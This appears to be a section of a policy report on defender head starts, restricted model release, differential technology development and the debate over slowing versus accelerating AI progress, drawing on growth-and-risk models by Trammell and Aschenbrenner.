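|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a critical software flaw, at many organizations | 1 to 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| First use of a new vaccine, if CEPI meets its goal | 100 days | Yes | Yes |
| Authorizing a new vaccine as fast as the first Covid-19 vaccines | 11 months | No | Yes |
| Making one dose for 8 billion people, at 500 million a month | 16 months | No | Yes, if production starts at once |
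| Taking an ordinary new drug from first human trial to approval | 10.5 years | No | No |

The vaccine rows are optimistic because production follows authorization. Authorization at Covid-19 speed and then 16 months of production would take 27 months, longer than any of the estimated leads. The estimated leads are therefore most useful for actively maintained software. For most biological threats, they are long enough to strengthen DNA screening or order masks but too short to develop a medicine and distribute it to everyone.

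### Whom restricted release protects

A developer can extend the head start by giving a new model to selected defenders first. Early access coincided with a large rise in the number of flaws that the companies in Project Glasswing disclosed, and their repairs also protect customers who never had access to the model.

How much a lead protects depends on its length compared with the time defenders need. If deployment takes m months on average and follows the exponential distribution in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the share of all defenders who finish during a lead of L months is

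s · (1 − e^(−L/m))

where s is the share with early access. If every defender has access and deployment takes a year on average, a six-month lead protects 39 percent of them. Doubling the lead would raise this to 63 percent, and so would halving the deployment time. Shortening deployment may be the easier of the two, since a developer can't control how fast its rivals advance.

If only a fifth of defenders have access, the same six-month lead protects about 8 percent of all defenders. The formula understates the benefit when the defenders with access make software that others use. It is more accurate for a hospital with its own unusual systems, which someone has to examine and repair on site.

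Among defenders, large companies that the developer already knows and trusts are the most likely to get early access. Small organizations may not know that a program exists or may lack the staff to use it. OpenCode got help during an attack only because it had applied in advance. Anthropic also excludes companies controlled from China, although people around the world use Chinese software and would be safer if its makers could fix more of its flaws.

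Restricted release works only until attackers get a comparable model. They might steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Pilz and colleagues name rival companies, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A rival developer might also publish an equally capable model. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 10 percent chance of matching the leader within six months. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The head start ends if any one of them releases its weights, so its length may depend on the least cautious developer near the frontier.

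Selling access through a company's own servers is easier to reverse than publishing weights, because the developer can still change the safeguards or close an account. Pilz and colleagues therefore favor controlled access over publication, so that trusted outside researchers can study a dangerous model without it being given to everyone.

### Choosing which technologies come first

Restricted release gives only a temporary head start, and only after someone has built the dangerous capability. Differential technology development is the attempt to influence what people build and in what order. According to Nielsen (2024), the term comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Under a later version, which Wen (2024) quotes in *differential technology development*, people should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential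 risks.

Bostrom argues that the timing of a technology, who develops it, and the circumstances of its development can matter as much as whether it is developed at all. Even if a weapon is inevitable, people are safer if a defense already exists when it arrives.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) observe that governments usually try to make each technology safer by itself, although technologies also affect each other's risks. For research policy, they propose considering related technologies together, delaying or stopping those that increase a particular risk, and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies limit the harm, safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk.

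Their model is climate policy, where governments have helped low-emission technologies replace more polluting ones. A solar farm is a substitute for a coal plant, equipment that captures the plant's carbon dioxide is a safety technology, and a sea wall is a defense. For engineered pandemics, a substitute might be a way to study a disease without making the pathogen more dangerous. DNA synthesis machines with built-in screening would be a safety technology, and air filtration would be a defense.

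Sandbrink and colleagues also see merit in defining technology more broadly to include methods and the design of institutions. A faster way to approve vaccines in an emergency would then count as a protective technology.

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, renamed the approach but kept its two practical requirements, that someone can anticipate what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable" and offer the approach as one consideration among others rather than a complete policy.

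### Paying for protection early

The simplest way to develop protections sooner is to fund them. Sandbrink and colleagues think their approach could guide government research budgets, philanthropy and corporate research. Grants shorten the research stage, so they help most when defenders are still looking for a defense that works.

AI companies and governments could also reserve some of their AI systems' research time for protective work. In case B of the delay model, where slow research holds the defender back, doubling research speed for both sides makes offense ready in year 5 and defense in year 7. If the defender had enough reserved capacity to do research four times as fast, it would be ready in year 4. Reserved capacity would help less in case A, where slow deployment holds the defender back.

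Outsiders would need a way to check that a company kept a promise to fund protective research. GovAI proposes requiring frontier AI companies to report how they allocate their research spending, which would make it easier to see how much goes to protection. The reports would need a clear definition of protective research, because a company might otherwise count ordinary product security.

Purchase commitments affect the later stages. A government promises to buy a set quantity of a product at a fixed price if someone makes one that meets its standard. Suppose a better reusable mask would cost $200 million to develop and has a 25 percent chance of working. A company would need to earn more than $800 million from a successful mask to expect a profit, and it might doubt that buyers would spend that much before an outbreak. If the government promised to buy 10 million masks at $100 each and they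 cost $10 each to make, a successful company would earn $900 million after manufacturing costs.

The government would pay nothing if the mask failed, and the company would have a reason to prepare its factory early. But a purchase commitment requires a standard written in advance. Writing one is easy for a mask, which has to filter a certain share of particles, and much harder for a treatment for an unknown disease.

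### Why the order is hard to control

Research meant to protect people can also help attackers. A project shortens the exposure window by the number of years it brings the defense forward, minus the number it brings the attack forward. If it brings a vaccine forward by three years and a weapon by one, the window shrinks by two years. If it brings the weapon forward by four years instead, the window grows by one.

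One response is to look for technologies that work only when someone is using them to defend, and *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could design them. Few inventions would meet this requirement, which is stricter than being mostly useful for defense, since even an air filter can embolden its owner to attack. A funder can still rank projects by how much they would help an attacker.

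Competition makes it hard to delay a dangerous technology. A company that holds back a profitable but risky product may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear that its rivals will continue the research in secret. Nielsen therefore describes the task as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential technology development. Protective products have the best chance when people want them for other reasons. Homeowners buy solar panels to save money, and a school may install air filters because of wildfire smoke.

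The most basic problem is that funders can change a technology's course early in its development, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know more, it may have spread too widely for anyone to delay it. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that the approach may still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread. This is more plausible for advancing defenses than for delaying the harm, because nobody can make a published method secret again, but a government can still pay for better masks.

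A technology's effects can also depend on what it makes possible later. Gene sequencing has helped people study dangerous viruses, and it is now the basis for detecting unfamiliar ones. Delaying sequencing because of the danger would also have delayed that defense. Funders can reduce this problem by choosing protections that work against many threats, but they can't remove it.

### The case for a slower pace

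If people can't reliably choose the order of inventions, they might instead slow the research that produces the most dangerous ones. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for pacing frontier AI, arguing that slower progress would leave time to put defenses in place. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow compared with AI, which took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

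GovAI proposes several ways to gain time:

- a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities;
- safety requirements that companies must meet before they continue development;
- monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the option to shut them down;
- international agreements to slow progress if necessary, with verification tools developed in advance.

It also recommends that governments prepare emergency plans for major AI-driven cyberattacks and for biological incidents. These plans matter because slowing AI progress does not protect anyone by itself. If progress paused for a year and nobody used the time to repair old systems or build stockpiles, the same attacks would become possible a year later.

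In the delay model, slowing research shortens the exposure window when defenders have more work left than attackers after the research ends. In case A, cutting the speed-up from fivefold to twofold shortens the window from 1.6 years to 1 year. In case B, where the defender is waiting for research, the same change lengthens it from 0.2 years to 2 years. A general slowdown would therefore help in some fields and harm others.

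A leader that slows down alone also loses its lead. If a careful company is 12 months ahead and pauses for 6 while its rivals continue, it has 6 months left. If it pauses for more than a year, a less careful company may be the first to discover the next dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues describe a proposal in which leading developers would pause together when they encounter capabilities they consider too dangerous. They expect this to work only while few others have those capabilities, because the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers who would have to join. On the GPT-3 figures, a two-year pause would have to include developers with a tenth of the leaders' budget.

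GovAI therefore wants agreements that let countries slow down "without fear of falling behind". But the countries would have to trust the verification. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, so a country that secretly broke the agreement might gain a great deal.

### The case that faster progress can lower total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the best formal argument against slowing down. The paper is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so its results don't directly apply to smaller disasters such as a cyberattack on a hospital.

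Their simplest model assigns each level of technology A a hazard rate δ(A), which is the risk of such a catastrophe per year. Total risk adds up the hazard at every level of technology, weighted by how long people spend there:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. The chance that civilization survives is e^(−X). Faster progress makes Ȧ larger, so people spend less time at each dangerous level and X falls.

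Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the chance is 78 percent.

Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because a constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Aschenbrenner makes the same point for general readers in *Securing Posterity* (Works in Progress), arguing that a civilization that stagnated in its most dangerous period would stay in danger until something destroyed it. Going back would not help much either. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

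The argument depends on later technology being safer. If the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration does not change whether it happens. The simple model includes no reason for the hazard to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one based on wealth.

### Why richer societies might choose safety

In the second model, a planner decides how much of society's possible consumption to give up for safety. Consumption is C = A·x, where x is the share that people keep, and the hazard rate is

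δ = c · A^α · x^β

with c as a constant. New technology raises the hazard because α is positive, and the planner can lower it by choosing a smaller x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than both α and 1. A society that gets richer can therefore reduce the hazard without consuming less than before, although each further sacrifice brings a smaller reduction.

A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the extra consumption. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less to people and they have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops.

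The hazard falls fast enough for long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly. In the model, γ measures how quickly it declines, and it has to exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate in economics. Faster growth then has a second benefit, because a planner who expects a better future has a reason to spend more on safety now.

They illustrate the size of the effect by simulating a sudden ten-year leap in technology. Before the leap, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. The leap immediately raises the yearly hazard to about 0.12 percent, but the world skips ten dangerous years, so the chance of long-term survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

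The 65 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to match other research and others to make the curve easy to see. The example also shows why people who accept the model can still disagree about speed. Someone mainly concerned about the next ten years would see a higher risk each year, while someone concerned about all future generations would see a lower total risk.

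### Where the argument for speed breaks down

The first limit matters most for AI-accelerated research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, the hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x now stands for policies and protective tools that improve at a fixed pace, with x = 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while protection improves at the same pace as before, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

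This resembles the problem with vaccine trials and old computer systems. If AI speeds up invention while institutions and construction keep their old pace, the model no longer supports acceleration. It would do so again if AI also made protection arrive faster, or if a richer society spent much more on protection.

That response is also an assumption, because the second model has a planner who makes the best choices by its own values. The planner can be quite impatient, but must weigh safety against consumption correctly and act on the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think actual policy is far from this standard. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slowing down safer. They also say their argument is no reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

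Commentators have applied the paper more broadly. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, for example, cites it to support the idea that faster AI may be safer. But the paper supports that idea only if AI speeds up protection about as much as danger, because faster AI is not the same as faster progress in everything.

A reader discussing an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises another objection, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe artificial general intelligence is easier to divide among many researchers than work on a safe version. If so, millions of AI researchers working in parallel would help the unsafe projects more. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that Aschenbrenner's argument fails if the peak of the curve is high enough. The commenter adds that people could flatten the curve without changing growth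 by spending a larger share of resources on safety.

According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version in which consumption caused the danger. He thinks the worst risks more plausibly come from technology, which would leave little reason to expect them to fall as people get richer. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands the criticism.

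### When the danger comes from change itself

In the models so far, danger depends on the technology people already have. In Bostrom's urn analogy, the danger may instead come from introducing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and make the yearly hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ measures how strongly the hazard depends on it.

Without any policy response, doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it takes to reach a given level of technology. Total risk on the way there is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to total risk, because people make the same discoveries, only sooner. If ζ is 0.5, total risk falls by 29 percent. If ζ is 1.5, perhaps because regulators can't examine so many new technologies at once, total risk rises by 41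 percent.

Good policy can make acceleration safer in this model too, if the same safety effort covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs about the same whether one laboratory is doing risky work or ten are. Protective equipment costs more as laboratories are added, because each one needs its own.

A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), combines the danger of existing technology with the danger of change. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this lowest-risk rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Accelerating beyond that growth rate would then make catastrophe more likely.

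The numbers below are invented. At today's speed, total risk is set at 0.1 from existing technology and 0.025 from change. The risk from existing technology is inversely proportional to speed, and the risk from change is directly proportional to it.

| Speed compared with today | Total risk from existing technology | Total risk from change | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 81% |
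| Same | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Twice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Ten times | 0.01 | 0.25 | 77% |

In this example, people are right both to want somewhat faster progress and to fear a tenfold acceleration. The best speed would be higher if change were less dangerous and lower if today's technology were safer. Nobody has measured either danger well enough to determine the best speed for AI-accelerated research, though the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would be a much larger change than the ordinary economic growth these models usually describe.

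Some proposals for a slower pace avoid part of this dispute because they apply to new AI capabilities rather than to all research. Under GovAI's speed limit, companies could still use their existing models to repair software or search for vaccines, and governments could keep installing filters and training staff. They would give up the protective discoveries that only a more capable model could make. That loss is probably small where finished defenses are waiting to be installed, and larger where nobody yet knows how to make the defense, as with an antiviral that works against many diseases.
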